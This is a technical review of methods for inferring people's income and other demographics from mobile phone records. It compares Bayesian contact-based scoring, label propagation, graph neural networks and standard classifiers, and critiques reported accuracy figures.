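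Contacts' records take longer to process and are harder to obtain than a user's own. *bandicoot* computes its individual and mobility features for a million users in less than 9 hours, but takes 39 hours with the network features because it must also load the records of each user's contacts. An operator also has only some of those records. If Hugo uses a rival network, Elena's operator logs his calls with her but not his calls to the rival's other customers.

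### Features by hand, by combination or from raw activity

Sundsøy and colleagues built 150 features by hand, in seven families. An analyst can explain each feature, such as the average top-up, but needs to know the local market and the operator's data formats to build it. Khan and Blumenstock (2016) object in *Predictors without Borders* that hand-picked features follow the researcher's intuition and may miss useful patterns. Omitting a feature can also make a related one look more important than it is.

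Ready-made software saves some of this work. Blumenstock (2018) used a Python library as a shortcut instead of an earlier system that generated features automatically. In *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023) computed 797 indicators for 535 households in Afghanistan. The four-country study by Aiken and colleagues used about 2,000 per person.

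A program can also generate features by combining simple choices. *Behavioral Modeling for Churn Prediction* (2015), a study on predicting which customers will leave an operator, defines eight such choices, including call or text, incoming or outgoing, and time of day. Eight choices with two options each would give 2⁸ = 256 features, and some of the study's choices have up to seven options.

Khan and Blumenstock's program chains operations together instead. To measure how much the length of a person's outgoing calls varies over the week, it

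1. keeps only outgoing calls
2. keeps only those the person made
3. groups them by day of the week
4. selects their duration
5. averages it for each day
6. computes the variance of the daily averages

Changing, adding or removing a step gives a different feature. Rules exclude meaningless chains, such as the variance of phone numbers, and leave several thousand valid ones. The program labels each feature as describing either the user's own activity or that of their contacts. Khan and Blumenstock used the features to predict who would adopt mobile money. Blumenstock and colleagues had already used a simpler version to predict wealth in Rwanda.

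The Rwandan study had several thousand features and only 856 labelled people, which made overfitting likely. The researchers therefore pruned the list with a method called the elastic net, which chooses weights β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ₁ Σₖ |βₖ| + λ₂ Σₖ βₖ²

Here yᵢ is person i's wealth and xᵢ is their list of features. The first term measures the prediction errors, and the other two penalise large weights. The penalty on absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding features from the model. The remaining features predicted wealth significantly better than a small set of hand-made features.

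*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) takes a middle course by choosing kinds of behaviour with an intuitive link to repayment, then computing many summaries of each. With a marker added for each missing value, this produced about 5,500 features.

A third option is to leave most of the summarising to the model. Sundsøy and colleagues gave a neural network a single number for the user's phone activity at each of the country's 8,100 towers. The network reached an AUC of 0.77 in classifying users as above or below median income, compared with 0.72 for the best conventional model using the 150 hand-made features. Conventional models did worse with the tower numbers than with the hand-made features. But the researchers do not report testing the neural network on the hand-made features, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the network and how much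 from the input.

The tower list also discards the time of each call and the person at the other end, so it is not entirely raw data. Analysts don't have to design new features for each country, but a model trained on one country's towers can't be applied to another's. In banking, *EventGPT* (2026) keeps more of the original data by training a model on clients' sequences of events, and compares this approach with using 114 hand-made features.

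Neural networks can also replace the hand-counted rings. *Multi-GCN* (2019) applies a graph neural network to phone data, in one case to predict who lives below the poverty line in an East African country. Each layer combines a user's features with their neighbours' features, so two layers bring in information from two steps away. Training determines how to transform that information, whereas Ring 2 adds it up. Unlike the tower list, a graph network needs the records of the people around the user as well as the user's own.

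## Guessing income from the contacts' incomes

The simplest way to use a communication graph is to assume that people earn about as much as the people they call. This requires the incomes of some of the contacts, but no list of features and almost no training. Fixman and colleagues built a version of this method in *A Bayesian Approach to Income Inference in a Communication Network*, first presented in 2016.

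Their matched network of bank clients has 2,027,554 users and 5,044,976 links, so the average user has about five contacts. The average user made about 15 calls to these contacts in three months. The country is Mexico, according to a companion paper on the same data, *Inference of Socioeconomic Status in a Communication Graph* (Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues, 2016). The researchers kept only users with more than five calls, and dropped those with incomes below 1,000 pesos ($54) a month or in the top 1%. They divided the remaining users into low and high income at 6,300 pesos ($340).

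The method depends on the rank correlation of 0.474 between the incomes of callers and the people they called. The researchers paired users at random and found that chance would almost never produce a correlation that high (p < 10⁻⁶). If the ranked incomes follow a joint normal distribution, two linked people are on the same side of the median about 66% of the time, so an analyst who knew one contact's income could guess the user's side with that accuracy.

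### Majority voting

Majority voting puts each user in the income group that most of their contacts belong to, and picks at random in a tie. It treats a user whose only contact has a high income the same as a user with ten contacts who all have high incomes, although ten contacts are much better evidence than one.

Suppose each contact independently has a 66% chance of being in the user's own income group. Majority voting is then right 66% of the time with one or two contacts, 73% with three and 78% with five. A second contact doesn't help because the guess stays the same if both contacts are in the same group and has to be random if they aren't.

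In the Mexican data, the guess was right 66% of the time, no better than this calculation predicts for a single contact. One likely reason is that many users have fewer contacts than the average, because a few well-connected people pull the average up. Another is that contacts are not independent. The incomes of five colleagues from the same office reveal less about a person's income than the incomes of five unconnected people.

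### Counting calls and allowing for doubt

Fixman and colleagues counted a user's outgoing calls instead of contacts, and made the estimate depend on how many calls there were. Let x be the share of a person's calls that go to high-income people in the long run. Before looking at the calls, the analyst treats every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After h calls to high-income contacts and l calls to low-income ones, the probability density of x is proportional to

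xʰ (1 − x)ˡ

This is a Beta distribution with parameters α = h + 1 and β = l + 1. It is wide after a few calls and narrows around the observed share as calls accumulate.

Both papers print the formula with the parameters the other way round, so that α counts calls to low-income contacts. But their text describes the result as the probability of belonging to the high-income group. As printed, the formula would give the highest scores to people who mostly call low earners, so α must count calls to high-income contacts for the rule to work.

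The rule itself uses the 5th percentile of the distribution, the value that x exceeds with 95% probability. If this is above a threshold τ, the user goes into the high-income group, and otherwise into the low-income group. Here are the scores for some invented users, with τ = 0.4:

| User | Calls to high earners | Calls to low earners | Share to high earners | 5th percentile | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
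| Pablo | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.34 | Low |
| Sofía | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.62 | High |
| Tomás | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | Low |
| Ursula | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.37 | Low |
| Víctor | 200 | 200 | 50% | 0.46 | High |
| Wanda | 0 | 0 | None | 0.05 | Low |

Pablo and Sofía have the same share of calls to high earners, but only Sofía has made enough calls to pass the threshold. The score uses only people's own calls and their contacts' incomes, so none of the six has to reveal their own income.

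Uncertainty always makes a user less likely to be labeled "high". That suits a bank that doesn't want to waste offers on people with low incomes. But it also means that the "low" group includes both users who mostly call low earners and users about whom the analyst knows almost nothing. As Ursula and Víctor show, it is easier for someone who makes many calls to be labeled "high", and with very many calls, any share above 40% is enough.

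The score reflects the share of a user's calls that are to high earners, not the probability that the user is one, although the papers describe the distribution as that probability. Suppose typical high earners make 65% of their calls to other high earners, and typical low earners make 35%. A user who makes 650 of 1,000 calls to high earners is almost certainly a high earner, but the Beta distribution would still centre on 0.65. The score can still rank users, and the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on users with known incomes.

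### How much the method gains

The Beta method reached an accuracy of 0.71, against 0.66 for majority voting and 0.50 for random guessing. Its AUC was 0.74. Overfitting is hardly a concern, because the researchers tuned only one threshold and had data on up to two million users.

The reason the method did better is less clear. Unlike majority voting, the Beta method counts calls rather than contacts, discounts small samples, and uses a tuned cut-off instead of one fixed at one half. Because the researchers changed all three at once, their comparison doesn't show how much of the five-point gain came from the treatment of uncertainty. A fairer test would have compared the Beta score with the plain share of calls to high earners, also with a tuned cut-off. The gain may not be stable either, since it was only about one point in a later comparison by Fixman and colleagues.

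The two 2016 papers also differ on the best threshold. One gives it as τ = 0.4 on the Beta score. The companion paper describes 0.4 as a limit on the false positive rate, the share of low-income users whom the method wrongly labels "high". If the second reading is right and the two groups are equally large, an accuracy of 0.71 means that the method correctly labels 82% of high-income users and mislabels 40% of low-income ones. The comparison of Pablo and Sofía holds either way, because any threshold between 0.34 and 0.62 separates them.

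Accuracy could also be lower than 0.71 for the people the method is meant for, who have no account at that bank. They may well have fewer contacts in the bank's file than the clients in the test network, and so resemble Pablo more often than Sofía.

### Five income groups

Fixman and colleagues extended the method to five groups by replacing the Beta distribution with its generalisation, the Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per group. Each parameter is the number of calls to that group plus one. If a user makes two calls to the second group, five to the third, three to the fourth and none to the others, the parameters are 1, 3, 6, 4 and 1. The distribution for any single group is a Beta whose two parameters are that group's parameter and the sum of the others. For the third group, this is Beta(6, 9), which has a mean of 0.40 and a 5th percentile of 0.21.

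The researchers tested each group separately, asking how well its score picked out the users who belong to it:

| Monthly income | AUC |
|---|---|
| $54–135 | 0.68 |
| $135–405 | 0.69 |
| $405–1,080 | 0.63 |
| $1,080–2,700 | 0.68 |
| $2,700 and above | 0.69 |

The paper does not report how often the method picks the right income group out of the five. The middle group is the hardest to recognise, perhaps because its members have both richer and poorer contacts. The Dirichlet distribution also ignores the order of the groups. A call to someone in the second-lowest group counts against the caller being in the lowest group as much as a call to someone in the highest does, though it is surely better evidence of a low income.

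### Thirty calls to one friend

The Beta method treats each call as separate evidence. Suppose a user makes 30 calls to one high-income friend and none to anyone else in the bank's file. The 5th percentile is 0.91, far above Sofía's 0.62, even though her 40 calls may have gone to a dozen people. The 30 calls repeat a single observation, the friend's income. If the analyst counted each contact once, the 5th percentile would be 0.22 and the method would label the user "low".

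Counting the calls to each contact could help, because a close friend may resemble the user more than someone the user called once about a delivery. But this depends on the trait, and for gender the reverse can be true. In *Inference of node attributes from social network assortativity*, Mulders, de Bodt and colleagues studied 160,818 phone users in a European country and found that people tended overall to communicate with their own gender. Among the 1% of links with the most calls and texts, however, people tended to communicate with the other gender, which the researchers attributed to couples.

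The study did not look at income, but partners can earn very different amounts, so the most-called number in someone's records may be a poor guide to what that person earns. Mulders and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving each link a weight based on how likely the two people are to be alike. The weight is 0.55 for ordinary links and falls smoothly to 0.40 for the strongest. A weight of 0.5 means that the link carries no information. An analyst could fit similar weights for income using pairs of users whose incomes are both known.

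### Label propagation

The Beta method applies only to users linked to at least one bank client. For users without labelled contacts, the distribution stays flat and the score is 0.05, as for Wanda. Label propagation can reach these users because it repeatedly updates each person's estimate using their contacts' estimates.

Brea, Burroni and Sarraute (2018), in *Inference of Users Demographic Attributes based on Homophily in Communication Networks*, used it to infer age. Each user x starts with a list g(x, 0) of probabilities, one per age group. A user whose age is known has a 1 for the right group and 0 for the others, and everyone else has equal probabilities. In each round t, the update is

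g(x, t) = (1 − λ) g(x, 0) + λ × (average of g(y, t − 1) over x's contacts y)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the contacts count. The same formula works for income. Suppose Paula has a high income, Quique talks to Paula and Raúl, and Raúl talks only to Quique. With λ = 0.5, their probabilities of a high income are:

| Round | Paula (known) | Quique | Raúl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
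| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Final | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

In the second round, Paula's income affects Raúl's number, though the two never talk. The effect weakens with distance, from 0.58 to 0.54. Paula's own number falls below 1 because the formula averages it with Quique's, but the analyst can ignore that, since Paula's income is already known.

The first term of the formula pulls each user's score back toward its starting value in every round. The version in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) leaves this term out, starts unknown users at zero and stops after ten rounds of averaging, because endless averaging would give everyone in almost any connected network the same score.

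Brea and colleagues ran their version on about 70 million users and 250 million links, with known ages for 500,000 people. They sorted users into four age groups and held back 20% of the people with known ages for testing. The method chose the right group 46.6% of the time, compared with about 36% for always guessing the most common group.

The method was right for 66% of users with four labelled contacts but only 41.5% of those with none, the people it was meant to help. The most common distance to the nearest labelled person was two steps. Looking beyond direct contacts therefore improved accuracy by about five percentage points over always guessing the most common group. The gain for income could be higher or lower, depending on how similar the incomes of people two steps apart are.

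An analyst can also keep only the confident estimates. Where the top probability was at least 0.5, accuracy rose to 72%, but only 2.4% of the test users qualified. With a threshold of 0.55, accuracy was about 81%, and 201 people qualified. This might suit someone looking for a few likely customers, but an agency that has to classify everyone can't leave out the uncertain cases.

In the example, Paula's income also comes back to her through Quique, as if it were new evidence. Belief propagation, the method Mulders and colleagues use, reduces this feedback. It computes a separate message from each user to each contact, which combines the messages from the user's other contacts but leaves out the one from the recipient. In a loop of three friends, some of one friend's information can still return through the other two.

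The researchers compared how well the two methods guessed gender in a network of 19,779 users. They started with simulated guesses that were 75% accurate, with higher-confidence guesses more often right. Belief propagation raised accuracy by 2.6 to 3.2 percentage points, and label propagation by 1.5 to 2.0. When confidence was unrelated to accuracy, both methods reduced accuracy.

In tests that started from known labels, belief propagation did better than label propagation when more than a quarter of users had labels, and worse when fewer did. Less than 1% of the users in the age study had labels, so label propagation, the simpler method, may be the better choice for a network like that one.

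A model can also pass along estimates of several traits together. In *Inferring User Demographics and Social Strategies in Mobile Social Networks*, Dong, Yang and colleagues inferred age and gender jointly in a network of more than 7 million users, with about 80% accuracy. Their model accounted for the link between the two, since a 20-year-old woman uses her phone differently from both a 20-year-old man and a 50-year-old woman. Income also varies with age, so it would be a natural third trait to add.

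### Spreading evidence instead of probabilities

Label propagation doesn't distinguish between a user about whom nothing is known and one whose calls are evenly split between the income groups. The first starts at 0.5, and the second would also have 0.5, even with strong evidence from 200 calls to each group. Their contacts then receive the same value from both.

*Graph Posterior Network* (2021) avoids this by spreading counts. A neural network first converts each node's own features into pseudo-counts, which serve the same purpose as the calls in the Beta method. The model then spreads these through the graph with personalised PageRank, which, like the update formula for label propagation, gives nearby nodes more weight than distant ones. Each node's totals become the parameters of its Dirichlet distribution. The fewer well-documented contacts a person has around them, the wider their distribution.

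When the counts from a user's contacts conflict, adding them up still narrows the distribution, even if they are evenly split. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) describes this as treating the disagreement as irreducible, so the model gives even odds with high confidence. This follows one of the axioms that *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024) lists for *Graph Posterior Network*: a node's irreducible uncertainty should be higher if its neighbours' predictions conflict more. More call records would reduce the uncertainty about Pablo's income, but they would do little for Víctor, whose calls are evenly split after 400 of them.

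### Graph neural networks

In the methods so far, the analyst decides how contacts influence an estimate. A graph neural network learns this from labelled users. In the common type that *Multi-GCN* builds on, one layer computes

hᵢ′ = ReLU(W Σⱼ hⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ))

hⱼ is person j's list of numbers, which starts out as their features. The sum runs over user i and i's contacts. d, a person's number of contacts plus one, keeps people with very many contacts from dominating. Training sets the weights W, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each additional layer adds information from people one step further away in the contact network.

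A standard graph network of this kind takes the contacts' features as input, such as how often they call, and uses known incomes only to correct its predictions during training. To give it the contacts' incomes, which the Beta method uses, the analyst must add the known incomes to the features. The analyst must then also keep each user's own label out of the prediction for that user, for instance by splitting the labels as described earlier.

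There is little direct evidence on poverty. The poverty test in *Multi-GCN* used only 422 phone users, with 20 poor and 20 non-poor users for training and 200 for testing. A standard graph network was right 55% of the time on the graph of calls and 50% on the graph of texts, the latter no better than chance. Linking everyone who had either called or texted each other also gave 50%. The paper's own method merges the two graphs into a common structure, then adds links that this structure supports and removes those it doesn't. It was right 59% of the time. With 544 call links among 422 people, most users had only two or three contacts to learn from, so the test is weak evidence of what a graph network could do with an operator's full data.

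*Temporal social network modeling of mobile connectivity data with graph neural networks* (Jaskari, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, from 247,732 users over three years, but predicted how many calls and texts pairs of people would exchange the next month. The best of its four graph neural networks beat a simple baseline in most cases, by a fairly small margin. The other three did worse than the baseline on average.

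Work on other kinds of graph suggests that simple averaging is hard to beat when neighbours are alike. *Beyond Homophily* (2026), which tested methods for finding the community around a given node, found that on such graphs label propagation often equalled or beat graph networks with few layers. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), averaging over neighbours matched or beat graph networks that first learn from unlabelled data. But on one graph where neighbours tend to differ, accuracy was 44.8% with two rounds of averaging and 64.5% with the nodes' own features.

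People's incomes resemble their contacts' incomes, but a correlation of 0.474 across the whole network leaves many exceptions. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) points out that a single graph usually contains both neighbourhoods where people are alike and neighbourhoods where they differ, which one overall figure can hide. A domestic worker who mostly calls wealthy employers is in the second kind of neighbourhood. Majority voting and the Beta method would both get that person's income wrong, and more calls would only raise the Beta method's confidence in the wrong answer. A graph network could in principle learn to recognise such cases from the person's own phone use, if enough of them are among the labelled users.

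## Which classifiers perform best

Once an analyst has turned the call records into a table with one row per user and one column per feature, they can use a general-purpose classifier instead of the graph methods. Researchers who infer income from phone data have mostly compared logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and feed-forward neural networks.

### How the four work

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the sum z into a probability:

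p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model uses z = −1 + 0.03 × (minutes calling high earners) − 0.1 × (calls from low earners). Elena, the example user, called high earners for 47 minutes and received two calls from low earners. Her z is 0.21, so the model gives her a 55% probability of having a high income. An extra minute calling high earners adds 0.03 to z whatever the user's other habits, unless the analyst creates a feature that combines those minutes with another habit.

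A random forest consists of decision trees. Each tree sorts users with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they called high earners for more than 40 minutes and, if so, whether they have more than ten contacts. The tree groups Elena with the training users who match her on each question, and her score is the share of high earners in that group. A single tree overfits easily, so the program grows many and averages their scores. It grows each tree from a random sample of users, with a random subset of features available at each question.

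Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it builds them one after another. Each new tree predicts the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and the program adds part of its prediction to the total. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as modern versions.

A feed-forward neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to it. The last unit outputs a probability. Without the non-linear functions, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, as in logistic regression. Unlike a graph neural network, a feed-forward network uses only the user's own row of the table.

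### The 2018 comparison

In the 2018 study that introduced the Ring and Cat features, Fixman and colleagues compared logistic regression and random forests with majority voting and their own Beta method, which they call Bayesian. Ring 1 holds the user's own totals, Cat 1 also splits them by the contacts' income, and Cat 2 adds the people one step further out. The high-income and low-income groups are the same size, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

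| Method | Features | Accuracy, users with a labelled contact | AUC, same users | Accuracy, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Contacts' incomes | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.565 |
| Bayesian method | Calls to contacts with known incomes | 0.693 | 0.746 | Not reported |
| Logistic regression | Ring 1 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.534 |
| Logistic regression | Cat 1 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression | Cat 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.577 |
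| Random forest | Ring 1 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.543 |
| Random forest | Cat 1 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.568 |
| Random forest | Cat 2 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.613 |

The researchers conclude that the Bayesian method performs best, based on its AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.714 for the best random forest. They add that "smaller is better", because the method uses only two numbers per user, the count of calls to high earners and the count of calls to low earners.

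The AUC column probably mixes two different quantities. For every method except the Bayesian one, the printed AUC matches the accuracy, which suggests that the researchers computed it from the final "high" and "low" labels instead of from scores.

To see why the two figures match, take a random high earner and a random low earner. Let r be the recall and s the share of low earners whom the model labels correctly. The model puts the pair in the right order with probability rs. It gives both the same label with probability r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s, and standard software counts half of these ties as correct. The total is

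rs + ½[r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s] = (r + s) / 2

For two groups of equal size, this equals the accuracy. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives the proof and shows that scikit-learn, the Python library that Fixman and colleagues used, computes the AUC of yes-or-no outputs this way. In their original paper, Fixman and colleagues obtained the Bayesian method's AUC of 0.74 by trying all possible thresholds, and they presumably did the same in 2018.

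The Bayesian method can be compared with the other classifiers using its published precision and recall. It correctly labels 79% of high earners and about 59% of low earners, so an AUC computed from its labels would be 0.69, below the forest's 0.714.

The paper doesn't give the forest's scores, so the two methods can't be compared on scores instead of labels. But the Bayesian method gained about 0.05 when the researchers used its full ranking instead of its labels. The forest would need to gain only 0.03 to match it, which is plausible because it averages many trees and so should produce fine-grained scores.

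Muschelli suggests that it is fairer to compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no output on accuracy, using the continuous score's best cut-off. On accuracy, the forest leads 0.714 to 0.693.

The results don't clearly favor the forest either. The paper does not give the number of test users. The margin of error on an accuracy of 0.71 would be almost three percentage points with 1,000 users and just under one with 10,000. The researchers also used cross-validation to choose the forest's settings, and they don't describe testing the chosen version on a separate set of users. The best of many settings tends to look slightly better than it is. This probably helped the forest more than the Bayesian method, which had only one threshold to tune.

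The forest also had more information. It was the most accurate only with Cat 2, which covers the contacts' contacts. With Cat 1, which covers direct contacts only, both the forest and logistic regression were less accurate than the Bayesian method. So "smaller is better" holds, by a small margin, only for an analyst who has information about direct contacts but not about their contacts.

### Forests against logistic regression

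Fixman and colleagues also observe that forests tended to do better than logistic regression. Among users with a labelled contact, forests did better by one to five points on five of the six feature sets, but not on Cat 1. They suggest that forests handle non-linear data better, and cite a similar finding from a 2016 study on predicting the outbreak of civil wars.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) re-examined the civil war study and showed that this finding depended on an error. Missing values in the training and test data had been filled in together, which leaked information about the test cases into training. With the error corrected, the random forest was not substantively better than logistic regression. The same was true of every other civil war paper Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed that claimed an advantage for complex models.

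The error in the civil war study removes the outside support for the phone results and is a reason to be wary of small leads between classifiers. It doesn't invalidate the phone results, which come from different data. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 research fields.

### The preference for recall

Because they preferred recall to precision, Fixman and colleagues also reported F4-scores. For majority voting they print an F4 of 0.712. The precision of 0.640 and recall of 0.826 in the same row give a different result:

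17 × 0.640 × 0.826 / (16 × 0.640 + 0.826) = 0.812

The first digit after the decimal point in majority voting's F4 of 0.712 is probably a misprint. Fixman and colleagues printed the same figure in their 2017 conference version. With the correction, majority voting, the simplest method they tested, has the highest F4, ahead of the Bayesian method's 0.783.

F4 is a poor guide to which classifier is best, however. A program that labels everyone "high" uses no call records, yet it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F4 of 0.94. That is higher than the F4 of every method in the study. F4 mostly favours a lax cut-off, and an analyst can loosen the cut-off of any model that produces scores.

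A marketer could instead decide how many people to contact and count how many high earners each method finds among them. Lenders use a similar measure, recall at a fixed approval rate, according to *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026). The 2018 paper doesn't make this comparison, so we can't tell from it which method would serve the researchers' clients best.

### Users without a labelled contact

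When the test includes people who have no contact in the bank's file, the methods that use contacts' incomes do much worse, while models with only the Ring features do about as well as before. A random forest with Cat 3 has the best accuracy, 0.614. The researchers give no figure for the Bayesian method, which needs at least one labelled contact.

Majority voting drops to 0.565 and finds only 20% of the high earners. The paper describes breaking ties with a coin toss, but tossing a coin for every user without labelled contacts would have found about half of the high earners among them. The low recall therefore suggests that the program put these users in the low-income group by default. Logistic regression with Cat 1 has almost identical precision and recall, so it probably learned much the same rule.

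Majority voting labels only about 13% of users "high", but 75% of those labels are correct, compared with 64% for the forest with Cat 3. A bank that wanted to send few offers to the wrong people might therefore prefer majority voting, although a stricter cut-off could also make the forest more precise.

### A neural network on tower activity

In the study by Sundsøy and colleagues, the choice of classifier made a much larger difference. They trained their models on 75% of their roughly 80,000 survey respondents and tested them on the rest. Here are the AUCs for telling apart people above and below the median household income:

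| Classifier | 150 hand-made features | Activity at each of 8,100 towers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Neural network | Not reported | 0.77 |

The classifiers ranked in the same order when identifying people below the poverty line. The neural network reached 0.74, the forest 0.69 and boosting 0.68.

The network's lead is too large to be luck, since with about 20,000 test users, chance would typically move an AUC by less than one point. The network also didn't overfit much. Its AUC on the training users was 0.80, only three points higher than on the test users. To limit overfitting, the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the inputs and units in each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one.

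With the tower data, the network beat the forest by 13 points. Sundsøy and colleagues attribute the trees' poor results to the large number of inputs for a fixed number of training users. The form of the data probably matters too. Most people use a small fraction of a country's towers, so when a tree splits users by whether they used one tower, it separates only a few people from everyone else. A tree would need many such splits to capture that a whole district is rich, whereas a neural network can combine weak evidence from all 8,100 towers at once.

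But logistic regression can do that too, by giving each tower a weight, positive in rich areas and negative in poor ones, and adding up the weights according to where a person uses the phone. The researchers don't report trying it. If it had also scored close to 0.77, the gain would have come from adding up the towers, not from deep learning.

As noted earlier, the network's lead over the forest with hand-made features (0.77 against 0.72) may also owe something to the different input.

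### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Jiang and colleagues tested boosted trees, neural networks and a newer type of model on 3,030 datasets from many industries, and none of the three was consistently the best. Earlier studies had disagreed, and Jiang and colleagues point out that some used very few datasets, in one case only five.

The results also depend on the kind of table. The research reviewed in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* consistently finds that boosted trees rank people better on credit data than linear models and plain neural networks do. Sundsøy and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their network had an unusual input. Jiang and colleagues note that neural networks have done best with uniform data such as images, and do less well on tables that have missing entries and mix variable types and value ranges. The 8,100 tower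 counts are all in the same unit, which makes them more like an image than a credit file. The 150 hand-made features, which range from handset brand to average top-up, form a typical mixed table.

Using phone data from four countries, Aiken and colleagues found that random forests and gradient boosting were about equally accurate, and that both were usually more accurate than LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In an earlier study in Afghanistan, they tried to identify the poorest households from call records. A random forest scored 0.67, gradient boosting 0.66, and logistic regression 0.65 with a penalty and 0.50 without one.

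The Afghan study had more features than households, so logistic regression without a penalty could fit the training data perfectly and still fail to predict outcomes for new households. Adding a penalty improved performance by 15 points, and switching from penalized regression to a forest added two more. Comparing the forest only with unpenalized regression would have greatly exaggerated its advantage.

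Tuning a model's settings can also reverse a ranking. *Predicting Poverty* (2025), which did not use phone data, compared models under different patterns of missing data. The random forest was the most consistent. With its default settings, the elastic net, a linear model with two penalties, did worse than the forest. After thorough tuning, it came close to the forest at predicting quantities and overtook it at predicting categories.

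Jiang and colleagues deliberately left all their models at default or standard settings, so their study can't show which would perform best after careful tuning.

The newer type of model in their study is a foundation model for tables. Their example, TabPFN, is pretrained on millions of artificial datasets before an analyst applies it to real data. Its developers designed it for up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Many phone surveys have few enough respondents, but the four-country study had roughly 2,000 features, so an analyst would have to discard most of them first.

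### Information or classifier

The studies by Fixman and colleagues and by Sundsøy and colleagues allow a direct comparison between changing the classifier and changing the information it uses. In the table below, a change of classifier means a different model with the same features. A change of information means adding the contacts' incomes in the Fixman study, and replacing the tower counts with hand-made features in the Sundsøy study.

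| Study | Change of classifier | Change of information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixman and colleagues, users with a labelled contact | 1 to 5 points of accuracy | 12 to 16 points |
| Fixman and colleagues, all users | 0 to 4 points of accuracy | About 3 points |
| Sundsøy and colleagues | 1 to 16 points of AUC | 8 to 10 points |

Among users with a labelled contact, the information a model uses clearly matters more than the type of classifier. The weakest model that used the contacts' incomes (a forest with Cat 1) scored 0.671, compared with 0.582 for the best model that didn't (a forest with Ring 2). Across all users, the contacts' incomes add much less, presumably because many people have no labelled contacts.

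Sundsøy and colleagues' results are the exception. The classifier made the largest difference there, but only with the tower counts, which suit trees badly. With the hand-made features, the forest and boosting were one point apart. The classifier probably matters a lot when it suits the form of the data poorly or has no protection against overfitting, and little otherwise.

*On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used trip diaries from three travel surveys in the Seattle area, each with more than 5,000 people. Adding features that describe the structure of a person's day, such as how evenly trips are spread over different purposes and whether the person travels alone, significantly improved predictions of income, age, gender and household structure. A network that predicted several traits together also did better than separate networks for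 each trait, especially when training data were scarce.

Their features depend on why people travelled and with whom, which call records don't include, so the gain may be a different size with phone data.

An analyst who already has the data can try several classifiers quickly. On a single processor core, Fixman and colleagues trained logistic regression on Cat 2 in under two seconds and a random forest in 96 seconds. The contacts' incomes improved accuracy far more than the choice of model did, but they had to come from a bank's customer file.

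## How accurate the predictions are, and what they measure

In Rwanda, the predictions of Blumenstock and colleagues correlated at 0.68 with individuals' surveyed wealth and at 0.92 with district averages from a government survey of 12,792 households. A district has about 50,000 of the 1.5 million subscribers, so most individual errors cancel in the average, but the differences between rich and poor districts remain. If the researchers had grouped subscribers at random, averaging would have shrunk the true differences between groups as much as the errors, and the correlation would have stayed at about 0.68.

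The gap was even wider in Togo. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, the correlation for consumption was 0.92 across prefectures and 0.46 across survey respondents.

Errors cancel less when predictions are averaged over smaller areas. In Rwanda, the correlation was 0.79 for village-sized clusters. Part of that came from the large gap between town and countryside, though a correlation remained within each. Blumenstock and colleagues also mapped areas with as few as 5 to 15 subscribers, but no other data are detailed enough to check the map. Averaging over ten people still leaves an error about a third as large as the error for one person (1/√10). Tan and colleagues argue that a poverty map's effective resolution is the scale at which its predictions stay accurate, even if the map is drawn in finer detail.

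### Four countries, seven measures

The 2026 study by Aiken and colleagues applied one procedure to four countries:

| Country | Whom the survey covered | Sample | Correlation for the asset index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan (2018) | Rural households in one province | 528 | 0.20 |
| Malawi (2024) | The five largest cities | 5,469 | 0.42 |
| Côte d'Ivoire (2023) | The whole country | 773 | 0.44 |
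| Togo (2018–19) | The whole country | 4,345 | 0.59 |

The researchers tested each model on a fifth of the sample. In Afghanistan this was only about 106 households, so the true correlation there could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.4.

They also trained separate models for other measures of well-being:

| Measure | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 to 0.57 |
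| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Household size | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

The multidimensional measure combines shortfalls in money, education and basic services. For consumption, the lower end of the range is 0.04 instead of 0.09 in the published version's abstract.

Only the Malawi and Togo surveys had data on income, according to Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix*. These were the two largest samples, so the near-zero correlations for income are not due to small sample sizes, but they come from only two countries.

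### Useful data and enough of it

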